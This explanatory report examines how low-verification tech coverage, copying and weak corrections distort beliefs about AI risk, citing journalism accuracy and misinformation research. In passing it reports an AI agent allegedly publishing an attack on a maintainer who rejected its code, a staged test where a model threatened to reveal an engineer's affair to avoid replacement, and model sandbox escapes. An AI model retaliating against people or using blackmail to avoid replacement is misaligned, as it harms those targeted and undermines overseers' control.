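# How low-verification tech media shapes public and policymaker beliefs about AI risk

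## What is low-verification coverage, and how does an AI event pass through it?

AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence systems will cause harm through misuse, malfunction, or behavior that nobody intended. AI companies test their models for such problems and publish the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Academics run experiments, and occasionally someone outside the industry encounters a misbehaving program and writes down what happened. These first-hand accounts are primary documents, and few are easy to read. For example, the system card that the AI developer Anthropic published with its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 was 120 pages long, according to Goldman (2025) in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*. Most people, including many officials, learn about such events from the news instead, often from stories based on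 other news stories.

### What the term covers

Low-verification coverage is news that an outlet publishes without checking the claim against the primary document or with a person who has direct knowledge. This is a working term, because media research has no agreed one. "Verification" is also a loose term. Zamith's *Verifying Information* gives a textbook definition: testing whether a statement is true by special investigation or by comparing data. Shapiro told Hong (2013) that verification is, for reporters, a "discipline of compromise". Shapiro and three co-authors interviewed 28 journalists, who strongly supported verification but made many pragmatic compromises. They took more care over names and numbers than over some other kinds of fact, and they often relayed a statement on one person's word.

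The term describes how an outlet handled a story, whatever the outlet's reputation, because respected outlets also sometimes fail to check what they publish. In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the Python charting library matplotlib, rejected a code change from an account named MJ Rathbun. He took the account for an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks online by itself. The account then published a post attacking him by name. Ars Technica, a respected technology site, covered the dispute and attributed to Shambaugh's blog several sentences that do not appear there. One of the two reporters, Benj Edwards, later explained that he was ill and rushing and had mistaken a ChatGPT paraphrase for a quotation, according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*. In Ars Technica's *Editor's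 Note* (2026), the site's editor called the error "a serious failure of our standards". TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* reports that the site fired Edwards.

Smaller publications did better with the same event. Willison (2026) summarised it in a few lines on a personal link blog, pointed readers to Shambaugh's own post, and wrote that the account "looks like" an agent. Another link blog, Pixel Envy, was even more cautious. Its *An Ars Technica Reporter Blamed A.I. Tools for Fabricating Quotes* called it irresponsible to take such an extraordinary story at face value, as the Wall Street Journal seemed to have done. Both blogs aggregated the story without doing any reporting, but they kept the uncertainty.

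### Churnalism and the Cardiff study

The nearest established word for low-verification coverage is "churnalism", which means recycling press releases and agency copy as news. The word blends "churn" and "journalism" and is usually credited to the BBC journalist Waseem Zakir. The two categories overlap heavily but not completely. A reporter may thoroughly check a press release before recycling it, and Ars Technica's story was low-verification coverage even though the writing was original.

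The standard evidence on churnalism comes from a Cardiff University study, *A Compromised Fourth Estate?* (Lewis, Williams and Franklin, 2008). It covered every domestic news item from five British daily newspapers and several BBC, ITV and Sky programmes over two weeks in 2006, a total of 2,207 press items and 402 broadcast items. The researchers looked for the press release, agency story or rival outlet's report behind each item.

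They traced 60% of the newspaper stories and 34% of the broadcast items wholly or mainly to such pre-packaged material. Only 12% of the newspaper stories contained none. About 30% reproduced agency copy almost word for word and another 19% relied heavily on it, but only 1% carried an agency credit. Most stories (87%) relied on one main source. In half of those, the newspapers made no visible attempt to verify the information or put it in context, and in 19% they did so thoroughly.

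The team could count only what showed on the page, so they would have missed a phone call that confirmed a press release. For the longer version of the study, *The Quality and Independence of British Journalism*, Lewis, Williams and colleagues also surveyed 42 journalists. Of these, 34 said that reporters check press material always or more often than not, though two thirds of the 42 also said that checking had declined. Recycled copy can also be accurate. The sample is British, twenty years old and unrelated to AI, so 60% can't be taken as the rate for AI news today.

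The economics probably do carry over. Lewis and colleagues use the media scholar Oscar Gandy's term "information subsidy" for the way that supplying a newsroom with finished material makes a story cheaper to run than its rivals. Businesses supplied 38% of the press-release material they found in newspapers, and charities and campaign groups supplied 11%. Newspapers relied on such material most in health news, which AI reporting seems to resemble closely, since reporters in both fields must handle technical claims from organisations with something to sell.

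### From document to reader

The route begins with the writer of the primary document, who usually has the logs and settings and can check more than anyone else. That document can still be incomplete. A company decides which tests to describe, and Shambaugh could not see who was running the agent that attacked him. In his follow-up, The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he reconstructed 59 hours of continuous activity by the account, with the attack eight hours in, and took this as good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously. He added that it was "still unclear" whether its operator, who came forward only later, had ordered the post.

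Next a reporter writes the first news story, sometimes from a press release or blog post about the document rather than the document itself. This reporter is the outsider best placed to check the claims, because they can open the source and call its author. Checking a 120-page system card might take a working day, while catching the false quotations in the Ars Technica story would have taken a text search of one public blog post. When time runs short, an experiment's set-up is an obvious thing to cut, because it needs several paragraphs and the result needs one line. The Cardiff team traced a 2006 story about fish oil from the British Medical Journal into the national press and apparently found only one journalist who had cited the journal article.

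News agencies then condense the event into a wire story, which other outlets may print under licence. An agency reporter can make the same checks but has less time for them. One at Britain's Press Association told Lewis and colleagues that he wrote about ten stories a day and usually spent no more than an hour on each. Reporters working at that speed can easily get dates wrong or drop qualifications. In April 2006 a parliamentary committee reported that the tax authority had paid out £15.8 billion in tax credits in 2004–05. The Press Association gave the year as 2003–04, and the Express repeated the mistake the next morning. Editors at other outlets have little reason to suspect agency copy. A national news correspondent said the news desk's usual order was to "take it off the wires and knock it into shape".

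After the wire services run a story, other sites rewrite it. A rewriter could follow the link back to the source, which takes minutes for a short post, but sites that depend on volume are short of time and have little to lose by skipping the check. *The When, Why, How and So-What of Verifications* (Barnoy and Reich, 2019) compared items that reporters had verified with items they had not, and concluded that reporters decide whether to verify mainly based on how they weigh the risks and opportunities. A rewriter has no source to offend and can blame the original outlet for any error.

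Coverage often drops expressions of uncertainty at this stage. On February 15, 2026, Future Humanism's *An AI Agent Wrote a Hit Piece on a Developer* (2026) said of the Shambaugh affair that "No human instructed it to do this." A day later, Shambaugh still called that an open question. Coverage also gets numbers wrong. *AI Agent Publishes Hit Piece on matplotlib Maintainer After PR Rejection* (2026), on an aggregator site, gives matplotlib 1.3 billion downloads a month, ten times Shambaugh's figure of about 130 million.

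Academic work on AI news tends to miss low-verification coverage. For *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected 921,057 links to online articles from six countries, then kept only the 178,172 on a curated list of news domains, to exclude aggregators and press-release sites. Their choice makes sense for a study of journalism, but it means findings about "AI coverage" may not describe what many people read.

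The next kind of coverage is the machine summary, an article or answer that software writes from other articles. Nobody checks one unless the publisher pays someone to, which cancels much of the saving. A summary can still be sound. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents. Its entry on the Ars Technica case, *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI-Generated Fabricated Quotes Published* (2026), has a summary labelled "AI generated" that gets the main events right. But software working from news stories cannot restore a condition or a date that the stories left out. When stories conflict, it may also have to choose between them. TheWrap reported that the Ars Technica article was taken down two days after publication, while 404 Media reported that it was taken down the same day.

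The coverage eventually reaches a reader, a chatbot that somebody has asked about the event, or an aide preparing a legislator for a hearing. All of them could, in principle, read the primary document, but for the aide that may mean spending a day on technical material about one item among dozens. Asking a chatbot is quicker but less dependable. When Shambaugh asked several about his own case, their safety filters often ended the conversation at once.

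Few stories pass through all of these stages in order. Lewis and colleagues found that some newspapers worked from the wire alone, some from both the wire and the press release, and some from the release without the wire. On all of these paths, copies can multiply quickly without adding a firsthand source. How many of them contain errors or are ever corrected is a separate question.

### Four kinds of event

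Much of the information lost as an event passes through this coverage is about what kind of event it was. Coverage tends to conflate four kinds that support quite different conclusions.

In a thought experiment, someone imagines how a system might go wrong and describes it, without running any software. The person might be a military officer giving a talk. A thought experiment can show that a danger is conceivable and worth testing for.

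In a staged test, researchers build a fictional situation and watch what a model does in it. Anthropic's testers put Claude Opus 4 inside an invented company and gave it access to internal emails showing that a newer system was about to replace it and that the engineer behind the decision was having an affair. The testers prompted it to consider the long-term consequences, and it frequently threatened to expose the affair. Goldman points out that the testers had designed the scenario to force the model to either accept shutdown or use manipulation. Headlines reported that the model "resorted to blackmail". A staged test can show what a model is able and inclined to do under stated conditions, but not how often those conditions arise.

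Sometimes researchers intend a test only as an exercise, but the model ends up acting on real computers that belong to outsiders. It may have broken out of its closed test environment, which is called a sandbox escape, or it may have used a connection that somebody left open by mistake. An escape is evidence about the model's abilities, while an open connection is mainly evidence about the testers' precautions. Either event can show how a model behaves when the target is real and whether the safeguards around testing hold.

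An incident in ordinary use happens outside any experiment. The attack on Shambaugh is an example, if the account behind it was run by an AI agent, as he believes. Such an incident can show that a harm occurs outside the laboratory, but one case is little evidence of how common the harm is. The facts are often less clear than in a test because nobody set out to record them. The AI Incident Database's record of *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) has "Allegedly" in its title, which seems right.

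Readers who mistake a staged test for an incident will overestimate how much harm AI is already doing, and those who mistake an incident for a stunt will underestimate it. According to The Shamblog, some people made the second mistake about the attack on Shambaugh because they read Ars Technica's retraction as doubt about the attack itself, when only the quotations were at fault.

### Framing, agenda setting and beliefs about risk

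News can also influence people without any factual error. Journalists frame an issue by choosing which aspects to stress, and that choice suggests what kind of problem it is. They can present the blackmail test as a machine turning on its makers or, as Goldman did, as a company being open about its product's faults.

Agenda setting is the influence of news on which issues people think are important, as distinct from what they think about those issues. Allaham and colleagues trace the idea to Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw's 1972 work. For example, weeks of stories about AI and jobs might make a reader rank employment higher among their concerns without changing their opinion on whether AI destroys jobs.

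"Beliefs about AI risk" covers four judgements: how likely a harm is, how bad it would be, how soon it could come, and whose job it is to prevent it. These can change separately, and the details a story omits affect different ones. When a story leaves out the conditions of a test, a harm seems likelier than the evidence warrants. A missing date can make an old model's failure look current. In Shambaugh's case, the omitted hedge mainly affects the judgement about responsibility. If an operator told the agent to retaliate, then somebody used a cheap tool for harassment and the operator is responsible. If nobody did, attention shifts to whoever built and released the software.

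## How often are news reports wrong, and what do corrections repair?

Scott Shambaugh was best placed to notice that Ars Technica's quotations from him were false, because he knew what he had written. Since 1936, researchers have relied on people in his position to measure newspapers' accuracy, sending each story to somebody named in it and asking that person to mark the mistakes.

### What the people in a story find wrong with it

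Mitchell Charnley, who taught journalism at the University of Minnesota, ran the first of these surveys. He mailed 1,000 items from three Minneapolis dailies to people named in them, and 46% of the items that came back contained at least one error. Only 591 people replied, according to a table of past surveys that the journalist Jonathan Stray reproduces in a blog post, though some accounts mistakenly apply the 46% to all 1,000 items. *Accuracy in Journalism* (Porlezza, 2019), an overview of the field, reports that respondents complained most often about the meaning of a story, and then about names and titles. Many of the errors had already appeared in earlier articles.

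Later researchers split errors into two kinds. A hard error is a mistake of checkable fact, such as a wrong name or number. A subjective error gives a misleading impression, for example by overplaying an angle or leaving out context, even if all the story's facts are right. In the seven pre-2005 surveys in Stray's table, people found errors of either kind in 41% to 60% of stories.

Scott Maier of the University of Oregon published the largest survey of newspaper accuracy in 2005. He sent out 4,800 stories from 14 American newspapers and got 3,287 back. Respondents found some kind of error in 61% of them and a hard error in 48%. The most common hard errors were misquotations (21% of stories), wrong headlines (15%) and wrong numbers (13%). Only 2% of stories had wrong dates. As for subjective errors, respondents thought that 28% of the stories lacked essential information, 18% sensationalised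 the matter and 11% understated it. A story could correctly report what an AI model did in a staged test and still lack essential information if it left out the set-up.

Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl (2012), in *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy*, repeated the exercise with 1,000 stories from five regional dailies in each country. Swiss respondents found hard errors in 60% of stories and Italian respondents in 52%. The team had expected Italy to do worst, but only 154 Italians replied (15%), so they treat the Italian figure as exploratory. They suggest that editing may explain some of the gap with the United States, where two editors usually read a story before it runs. European reporters tend to check one another's work instead. Swiss respondents may also have been quicker to report small errors, since they rated their hard errors 2.5 on average on a scale from 1 (minor) to 7 (major),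 against 2.8 in the United States.

### How many errors newspapers correct

Maier then studied how often newspapers correct such errors. His study covered 3,600 stories from ten metropolitan dailies and counted only hard errors. Jack Shafer's column in Slate gives the fullest account of the results. About 69% of the people contacted replied, covering roughly 2,480 stories. They reported 2,615 errors in 1,220 stories, so about half of the stories covered had errors, with a little over two each on average. The newspapers published corrections to 23 of the 1,220 (1.9%), and none of the ten corrected more than 4.2%.

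One explanation is that editors did not know about the errors. Only 130 people said they had told the newspaper, but their complaints produced just four corrections, or 3.1%. The other 1,090 stories got the remaining 19 corrections, or 1.7%. Complaining may have helped a little, though with four cases the difference could easily be chance.

The claims that 98% or 97% of errors go uncorrected are based on counts of flawed stories, not errors. The 98% is the uncorrected share of all flawed stories, and the 97% is the uncorrected share of those that somebody complained about. If each correction dealt with one error, the newspapers corrected 23 of 2,615 errors, which is under 1%. A correction can deal with several errors, so the true share is unknown.

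In Nieman Reports' *Let's Talk*, Maier explains the low numbers. Many people thought the error was too trivial to report, and others thought that complaining would be useless or that the newspaper might retaliate. Complaints also got lost inside newsrooms, and the Washington Post's ombudsman found a backlog of hundreds of correction requests, some of them years old. Reporters also have little reason to volunteer corrections. Porlezza and colleagues compare their position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does best by not cooperating, because a reporter who corrects every slip looks less accurate than colleagues who keep quiet.

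The number of corrections an outlet publishes is a poor guide to the number of errors it makes. The New York Times averaged one correction a day in 1982 and nine a day in 2004, an increase Shafer attributes to the newspaper inviting readers to phone or email about mistakes. After National Public Radio adopted a vigorous corrections policy, it posted nearly as many corrections in one month as in the previous two years. Ranking technology sites by how few corrections they publish would probably penalise the careful ones.

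Online, an outlet can also change a story without telling anyone. Columbia Journalism Review describes a case at McClatchy, an American newspaper group, where an AI tool produced an article from reporters' work. The reporters reviewed the article but missed an error. When somebody noticed, McClatchy removed the line without publishing a correction, apparently against its own policy. An executive said that journalists had confirmed the article was factual before publication. A silent fix helps later readers, but not people who have already read the story or sites that have already copied it.

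### How Maier's figures changed in the retelling

Maier's main finding is cited as both 59% and 61%, and both figures are correct. His 2005 paper gives 61% for 14 newspapers, and he gives 59% for a wider audit of 22 newspapers that he carried out with Philip Meyer. Porlezza and colleagues note that Maier and Meyer also classified errors slightly differently. Stray attributes the 59% to the 14 newspapers, although his own table has 61%. Poynter (2012) gives 59% and dates the study to 2007.

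The larger errors concern what the percentages measure. The European Journalism Observatory's *More errors in US newspapers* (2006) reports that 61% of stories contained "factual inaccuracies", but the figure for factual errors was 48%. Newswatch's *Almost 98 per cent of errors in US newspapers go uncorrected* describes 1,220 flawed stories as 1,220 errors in one passage, though it gives the right numbers further down. It also puts the uncorrected share of reported errors at 98%, while Maier puts it at 97%. A later item from the European Journalism Observatory says that 98% "of all errors" go uncorrected. Maier is partly responsible for this last error, because the title of his conference paper says that corrections represent two percent of factual errors.

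Specialists also make mistakes with these figures. Porlezza's overview makes the American and Swiss error rates look alike by listing Maier's 61% and the Swiss 60% in the same column of a table, but the American figure counts every kind of error and the Swiss one counts only hard errors. For hard errors alone, the rates are 48% in the United States and 60% in Switzerland.

The Wilson Quarterly's *Forget the Error*, a digest of other people's articles, condensed Shafer's column accurately, keeping the 2,615 errors, the 4.2% ceiling and the four corrections from 130 requests. None of the mistakes in other summaries reverses Maier's finding, and they aren't all in the same direction. The 61% figure exaggerates the rate of factual error, while 98% "of all errors" may make newspapers look better than they should. Stray made one of these mistakes despite quoting Maier's paper at length.

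### How far to trust the figures

Maier assumed that the people named in the stories were right, but they have an interest in how they appear and rarely blame themselves. When Porlezza and colleagues asked sources why errors had happened, about a quarter of the answers in both Switzerland and the United States were that the reporter had not understood the subject, and under 2% were that the source had supplied bad information.

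Tillinghast (1982), in *Newspaper Errors*, had already tested the assumption. He collected 270 marked-up stories from two newspapers in San Jose, California, and showed the complaints to the 47 reporters responsible. The reporters disputed 78% of the 200 complaints that did not concern headlines. They conceded 46% of the alleged hard errors but only 5% of the alleged subjective ones. Tillinghast counted misquotations as subjective errors because he found that most complaints about them were matters of judgement. Maier counted them as hard errors, and they are his largest category, so his 48% probably includes many complaints that reporters would have rejected.

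The reporters admitted about 44 errors, which can have affected at most 16% of the 270 stories. (Tillinghast's estimate that two stories in ten contain an admitted mistake treats a share of complaints as a share of stories.) The people named in the same stories found errors in 47% of them. The true rate is presumably somewhere in between, because the reporters also had an interest in the result. Those over 35 conceded 40% of the complaints against them and younger reporters 14%, and it seems unlikely that complaints against the younger ones were so much less often justified.

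*Source Control and Evaluation of Newspaper Inaccuracies* (1982), a companion paper by Tillinghast, examines when a person who complains about a story is likely to be right. Reporters mostly accepted complaints when the disputed fact came from that person or was about them, such as the spelling of a name. They also tended to accept an expert's complaint that a qualification had been dropped. In one story, a fire captain appeared to say that bottle rockets were the major cause of fires in the metropolitan area, when he had said they were the major cause of fires started by illegal fireworks. The story may have used only his own words, but the omission changed their meaning. Reporting what a model did without saying what the testers had told it to do is the same kind of mistake. An AI researcher who complains about such an omission is therefore the kind of person Tillinghast's reporters usually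 believed, unlike one who complains that the story made the company look bad.

A small neutral check supports the higher estimates. According to Porlezza and colleagues, an Irish team fact-checked 54 newspaper items in 2009 and found errors in 29 (54%). But when the same team surveyed people named in Irish stories, only 3.4% of the 134 who replied called the errors they found serious or very serious. Shafer likewise says most of the errors in Maier's correction study were relatively minor. These findings therefore don't show that half of all newspaper stories mislead their readers.

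The surveys also probably miss errors. Respondents can judge only the parts of a story they know about. William Blankenburg, who ran one of the 1960s surveys, found that people were less critical of reporters they knew personally.

The bigger problem for AI news is the surveys' narrow coverage. Maier collected only local, bylined print stories from American dailies before 2008, excluding the wire copy that makes up much of what other outlets reprint. German research offers a partial substitute. Barbara Baerns found that about 90% of the items in agency news were correct, but that newspapers multiplied the errors in the rest instead of fixing them. Little of the evidence here covers purely digital news. A 2017 study summarised by NewsLab found spelling and grammar error rates of mostly 10% to 15% across news sites, but these rates are a poor measure of factual accuracy.

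Porlezza's list of accuracy studies on particular subjects includes science, social issues, wire copy and television news, but not AI. Science is the closest comparison. In the studies that Tillinghast reviewed, general news had 0.75 to 1.5 errors per story, while specialised subjects such as science had 2.16 to 6.2, and only 9% to 31% of specialised stories were free of error. Tillinghast's own survey found fewer errors in specialised stories than in general ones, but its specialised stories were mostly about schools and transport, which a local reporter may know well. If AI coverage follows the older pattern for science, one hard error in every two AI stories would not be surprising, and missing context would be even more common. This estimate extrapolates from newspapers of the 1970s, and a survey that asked researchers to check the AI stories that name them could easily overturn it.

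### Exaggeration that begins in the press release

A reporter can copy a source faithfully and still mislead readers if the source exaggerates. To see how often this happens, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, compared 462 press releases on health research, issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011, with the journal articles behind them and the 668 news stories that followed. They counted a statement as exaggerated if it went further than the journal article did, for example if the article reported that people who drink wine have more of some disease and the press release said that wine causes the disease.

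| Type of exaggeration | Press releases that contained it | News stories that contained it, if the release did | News stories that contained it, if the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmer advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| A cause claimed from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| A conclusion about humans from animal, cell or simulation studies | 36% | 86% | 10% |

By a rough calculation from these figures, 70% to 85% of the exaggerated news stories followed an exaggerated press release. In the rest, journalists added the exaggeration. Sumner and colleagues hold the scientists mostly responsible, since they usually help draft the release and approve it.

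Exaggerating research in press releases did not bring universities much extra coverage. Of the releases that exaggerated causal claims, 57% led to at least one news story, compared with 50% of the others, and the difference was not statistically significant. Releases with caveats got no less coverage than those without, and possibly more, though few releases had caveats.

The study is observational, so it cannot prove that the releases caused the exaggerated stories. Press officers and reporters might have made the same overstatement because of something in the journal article. The study also measured exaggeration against the journal articles, which can exaggerate too. Even so, it is fairly clear that a reporter who checks a draft about AI only against the company's announcement may miss a mistake the announcement already contains, and will need the system card or paper to find it. Sumner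 and colleagues looked only for exaggeration, but an AI company's announcement could be wrong in either direction, because the company has reasons to make a model sound powerful and also reasons to make it sound safe.

### What a correction does to belief

Since the 1980s, psychologists have studied how people respond to corrections they have read, mostly using invented stories. *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?* describes the standard experiment. People read a report of a warehouse fire that blames carelessly stored flammable liquids, and some of them then read that there were no such liquids. Later the experimenters ask questions such as what could have caused the explosions. In what is called the continued influence effect, many people who read the correction still reason as though the liquids had been there, even though they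 remember the details of the story well.

There are two ways to measure how well the correction worked, and the literature is confusing unless one keeps them apart. An experimenter can compare people who saw the correction with people who saw only the false report, which shows how much the correction helped. Or the experimenter can compare them with people who never saw the false report, which shows how much damage remains. Imagine that 20% of people would blame flammable liquids without any prompting, that the false report raises this to 60%, and that the correction brings it down to 25%. The correction has then worked very well, and it has also failed to remove the effect. (These numbers are made up.)

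Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, mostly fit this picture. They give their results as a correlation, *r*, where 0 means no effect and, by convention, 0.1 is small, 0.3 is moderate and 0.5 is large. *How to unring the bell* (Walter and Murphy, 2018) pooled 65 studies and found that corrections had a moderate influence on belief in misinformation (*r* = 0.35). *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) pooled 32 studies with 6,527 participants to measure how much influence misinformation kept after it was corrected. The remaining effect was *r* = –0.05, which is about a tenth of a standard deviation and only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.045). So the continued influence effect seems real but small on average.

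That average comes largely from people reading made-up stories in experiments. Walter and Murphy found that corrections worked much better on misinformation constructed by researchers (*r* = 0.48) than on real-world misinformation (*r* = 0.14). Corrections were also weaker in politics (0.15) than in health (0.27). People bring opinions and loyalties to real claims that they don't have about invented stories. AI news is hard to place because few readers have a prior view about what happened in a particular test of a particular model, which should make a correction easier to accept, but many have a view about whether AI is dangerous or overhyped.

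Researchers disagree most about whether corrections work for scientific claims. According to *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases*, a meta-analysis of corrections to science misinformation, including claims about COVID-19 and climate change, found no significant effect on average. *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, a critique by L. H. Butler and others published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025, reached the opposite conclusion. Chan and Albarracin (2025) defended their meta-analysis in the same journal, in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*. The disagreement may partly come from their combining studies from several research traditions, including belief updating, debunking and continued influence. These traditions ask different questions and do not all use the same comparison group, so an average across them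 is hard to interpret. A non-significant average also does not show that corrections do nothing.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is more encouraging. An American Psychological Association consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, concludes that debunking generally reduces false beliefs but does not eliminate them. It cites research that found fact-checks effective in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom.

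In all these experiments, the researchers showed participants the correction. But newspapers corrected only 2% of Maier's flawed stories, and some people who read the corrected stories will have missed the correction. For everyday news errors, it is probably a much bigger problem that corrections are not published or do not reach readers than that readers do not believe them.

Headlines make corrections harder to deliver. People named in American news stories found the headline wrong 15% of the time. In Switzerland the figure was 27%, making it the most common hard error there. Reporters don't usually write their own headlines, so a careful article can run under an inaccurate headline. An editor's note at the foot of the article will not reach anyone who saw only the headline in a feed.

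### Which corrections work best

The best-supported advice for corrections is to explain what happened as well as withdraw the false claim. People build a mental picture of an event, and a bare retraction leaves a gap in it. They often prefer a complete but false account to an incomplete one, according to *Changing beliefs or changing behavior?*, a review of methods for countering misinformation. For example, an outlet that wrongly reported that an AI model blackmailed someone in a real office should say that the testers invented the office and the emails, because "the story was inaccurate" leaves readers to guess which part was wrong. *The continued influence effect and situation models* (Hey, Schaper and Bayen, 2026) tested this theory on 435 people who read a fictitious news report and its retraction, and presents the results as evidence for it.

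The best length for the explanation is less clear. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* reports that refutations with reasons work better than simple retractions, and that long refutations appear to work better than short ones. But an earlier meta-analysis found that more detailed debunking was associated with stronger persistence of the false belief. Researchers may write their longest rebuttals for the false beliefs that are hardest to correct, which would produce that association even if detail helps. The evidence on length is too weak to favor long or short explanations.

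A correction can safely repeat the false claim. Editors sometimes worry that repetition will make the claim more familiar and so more believable, but studies have failed to reproduce this backfire effect, as *Misinformation reminders enhance belief updating and memory for corrections* notes. Reminding people of the original claim seems to help them remember that it was wrong. The format of a correction has a limited effect on how well it works, according to Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues (2021) in *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation*. The consensus statement reports that corrections worked equally well in a rude, friendly or neutral tone.

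How much influence remains after a correction also depends on the content of the false report. *Continued influence of misinformation in times of COVID‐19* describes an experiment in which corrections eliminated the effect of false good news but not of false bad news. The corrections reduced both effects by the same amount, but the bad news had moved people further to begin with. If this carries over to AI, a false alarm about a dangerous model will influence people more after correction than a false reassurance will. But a false reassurance may be less likely to be corrected at all, since it gives nobody named in the story much reason to complain.

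Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections work better when they come from the source of the original error, so an outlet that corrects itself has an advantage over an outside fact-checker. Corrections work less well when people attributed the false claim to a credible source, had encountered it several times, or received the correction late. A mistaken wire story about AI can easily meet all three conditions. It carries a respected agency's name, a reader may see it on several sites in one day, and any correction has to wait until someone notices the mistake and persuades the agency to act. The agency can then correct its own copy in minutes, but it doesn't control other outlets' rewrites.

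## How does one report become hundreds, and how much evidence do the copies add?

*The Production of Information in an Online World* (Cagé, Hervé and Viaud, 2017), a study of online copying, found that in France in 2013 a second outlet covered a story within 22 minutes of the first in half of all cases. Even an agency that corrects a story within an hour may therefore do so after another outlet has covered it. The study was revised in 2019 and published in an economics journal in 2020.

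### A year of French news

Cagé and colleagues collected everything that 86 French newspapers, broadcasters, online-only sites and news agencies, including Agence France-Presse (AFP), put online that year. With Reuters' French dispatches, this came to about 2.55 million documents. Their software compared documents by their most distinctive words and grouped those about the same event, closing a group once a day passed without a new document. They kept groups of more than ten documents from at least two outlets, which left 25,215 stories. The average story had 34 documents from 15 outlets, and the largest 1% had about 270 or more documents each.

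A second program searched each document for passages of at least 100 characters that matched word for word something already online about the same story. 32.6% of the text was new. More than half of the documents had less than 20% new text, although 22% were entirely new.

In a quarter of stories, the second outlet published within about four minutes of the first, which is too little time for a reporter to check a 120-page system card. In a tenth, the gap was under six seconds. Some outlets post AFP copy automatically, so a story can be published before anyone there has read it.

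The paper's abstract describes a quarter of stories as "reproduced" in that time, which slightly overstates what the team measured. They timed the gap between the first and second documents on a story. In 84.5% of stories the information came from a public source such as a government, a company or a sports event, so two outlets may publish within a minute of each other because both received the same press release. The software can also mistake the first outlet to paste a press release for its author, which exaggerates copying between outlets. But it doesn't detect rewording at all, which is how many rewrite sites work.

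Most of the copied text came from news agencies under licence, and 69% of the rest is original. But only 3.4% of the documents that copied a competitor named the outlet they copied. New wording is also weak evidence of reporting, since Ars Technica's false quotations would count as original text.

### Why outlets copy

Copying a story costs almost nothing, and advertisers pay by the view regardless of who did the reporting. Cagé and colleagues cite a Deloitte estimate that a visit to a newspaper's website was worth €0.04 to €0.08. Suppose checking an AI story against a system card takes a reporter a day and costs the outlet €200. The outlet would then need 2,500 to 5,000 extra visits to recover the cost. That is conceivable at Le Monde, where the average article had nearly 20,000 visitors in 2017, but not at a site with a few hundred readers per story.

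Readers favor original work. Original text was a third of what the French outlets published but between 45% and 61% of what people read. The range is wide because the team had no visitor counts for individual articles and had to estimate them. The 45% assumes that all the articles an outlet published on one day were equally popular, while the higher figures divide each outlet's traffic among its articles by how often people shared them on Facebook or Twitter. Even if the 61% is right, nearly two fifths of what people read was copied.

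The team also compared articles about the same event. An article with 50 percentage points more original text received about 40% more Facebook shares. The outlet that broke the story got more than twice as many shares as it would have otherwise. For the other outlets, publishing 41 hours after the first, about how long an average story lasted, was associated with only 11% fewer shares. If these correlations reflect what readers want, an outlet that can't be first loses little by taking an afternoon to read the primary document. Many copy at once anyway, presumably because an agency story they have already paid for costs nothing more to run.

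### Why a correction at the source may not reach the copies

News agencies notify subscribers when they correct or withdraw a story, usually with replacement text. If an editor pasted the story in by hand, somebody has to see the notice, find the page and change it. If software imported the story, it may be able to import the correction too.

Automatic updating seems to be possible where outlets share a publishing system. National Public Radio distributes its stories to the websites of local stations. In October 2026, WUKY in Kentucky and Aspen Public Radio in Colorado both ran *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026). Hidden data on both pages identify National Public Radio's page as the original. The two pages last changed within a fifth of a second of each other, 20 minutes after publication, so one system probably pushed the change to both.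 This single case suggests that a change can spread to licensed copies, but it doesn't show how often corrections do.

An outlet that rewrites a story without a licence isn't notified when the original is corrected. It seldom names its source, so a reader who hears about the correction may not connect it with the rewrite. French outlets that copied another outlet's article reused 24% of its text on average, so a qualification in the rest never reached the copy's readers. The average story was over in 41 hours, so a correction on the third day would come after most readers had moved on, though search engines and chatbots can still find the page.

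### What five articles are worth

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a claim about an AI model starts out 20% likely to be true. Reporters who check such claims publish 90% of the true ones and 30% of the false ones, so a checked report is three times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, one checked report multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 3, from 1:4 (20%) to 3:4 (43%). Five reporters who check independently multiply the odds by 3 five times, to 243:4 (98%).

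Now suppose one reporter checks the claim and four outlets copy the report. The copiers would have run it whether the claim was true or false, so their copies don't change the odds. A reader who has seen all five articles should still think the claim is 43% likely.

The answer changes quickly if some of the copiers do their own checking and confirm the claim:

| Five articles, of which | Probability that the claim is true |
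|---|---|
| 1 is a checked report and 4 are copies | 43% |
| 2 are checked reports and 3 are copies | 69% |
| 3 are checked reports and 2 are copies | 87% |
| 5 are checked reports | 98% |

Readers usually can't tell which outlets checked. Suppose each copier has a one in ten chance of checking the claim and otherwise runs the story regardless. Those that check publish true and false claims at the same rates as before. Four copies then raise the probability that the claim is true only from 43% to 49%.

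Wide coverage is weaker evidence than it seems. If 100 outlets handle the story this way, about 99 will run it if the claim is true and about 93 if it is false, so a reader should expect to see it everywhere either way. The few outlets that looked into the claim and dropped it provide the most useful evidence, but readers rarely hear about them.

Checks also have to be independent. If five reporters phone the same press officer, their stories share one source, and if the company exaggerated in its announcement, all five will repeat the exaggeration. AI news is especially prone to this because the company often holds the only logs. Ten reporters who each read a system card can confirm what the company wrote, but they add little evidence about whether its tests were sound. To check the tests, someone has to run a similar one or examine the company's records.

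### How sensible editors can all be wrong

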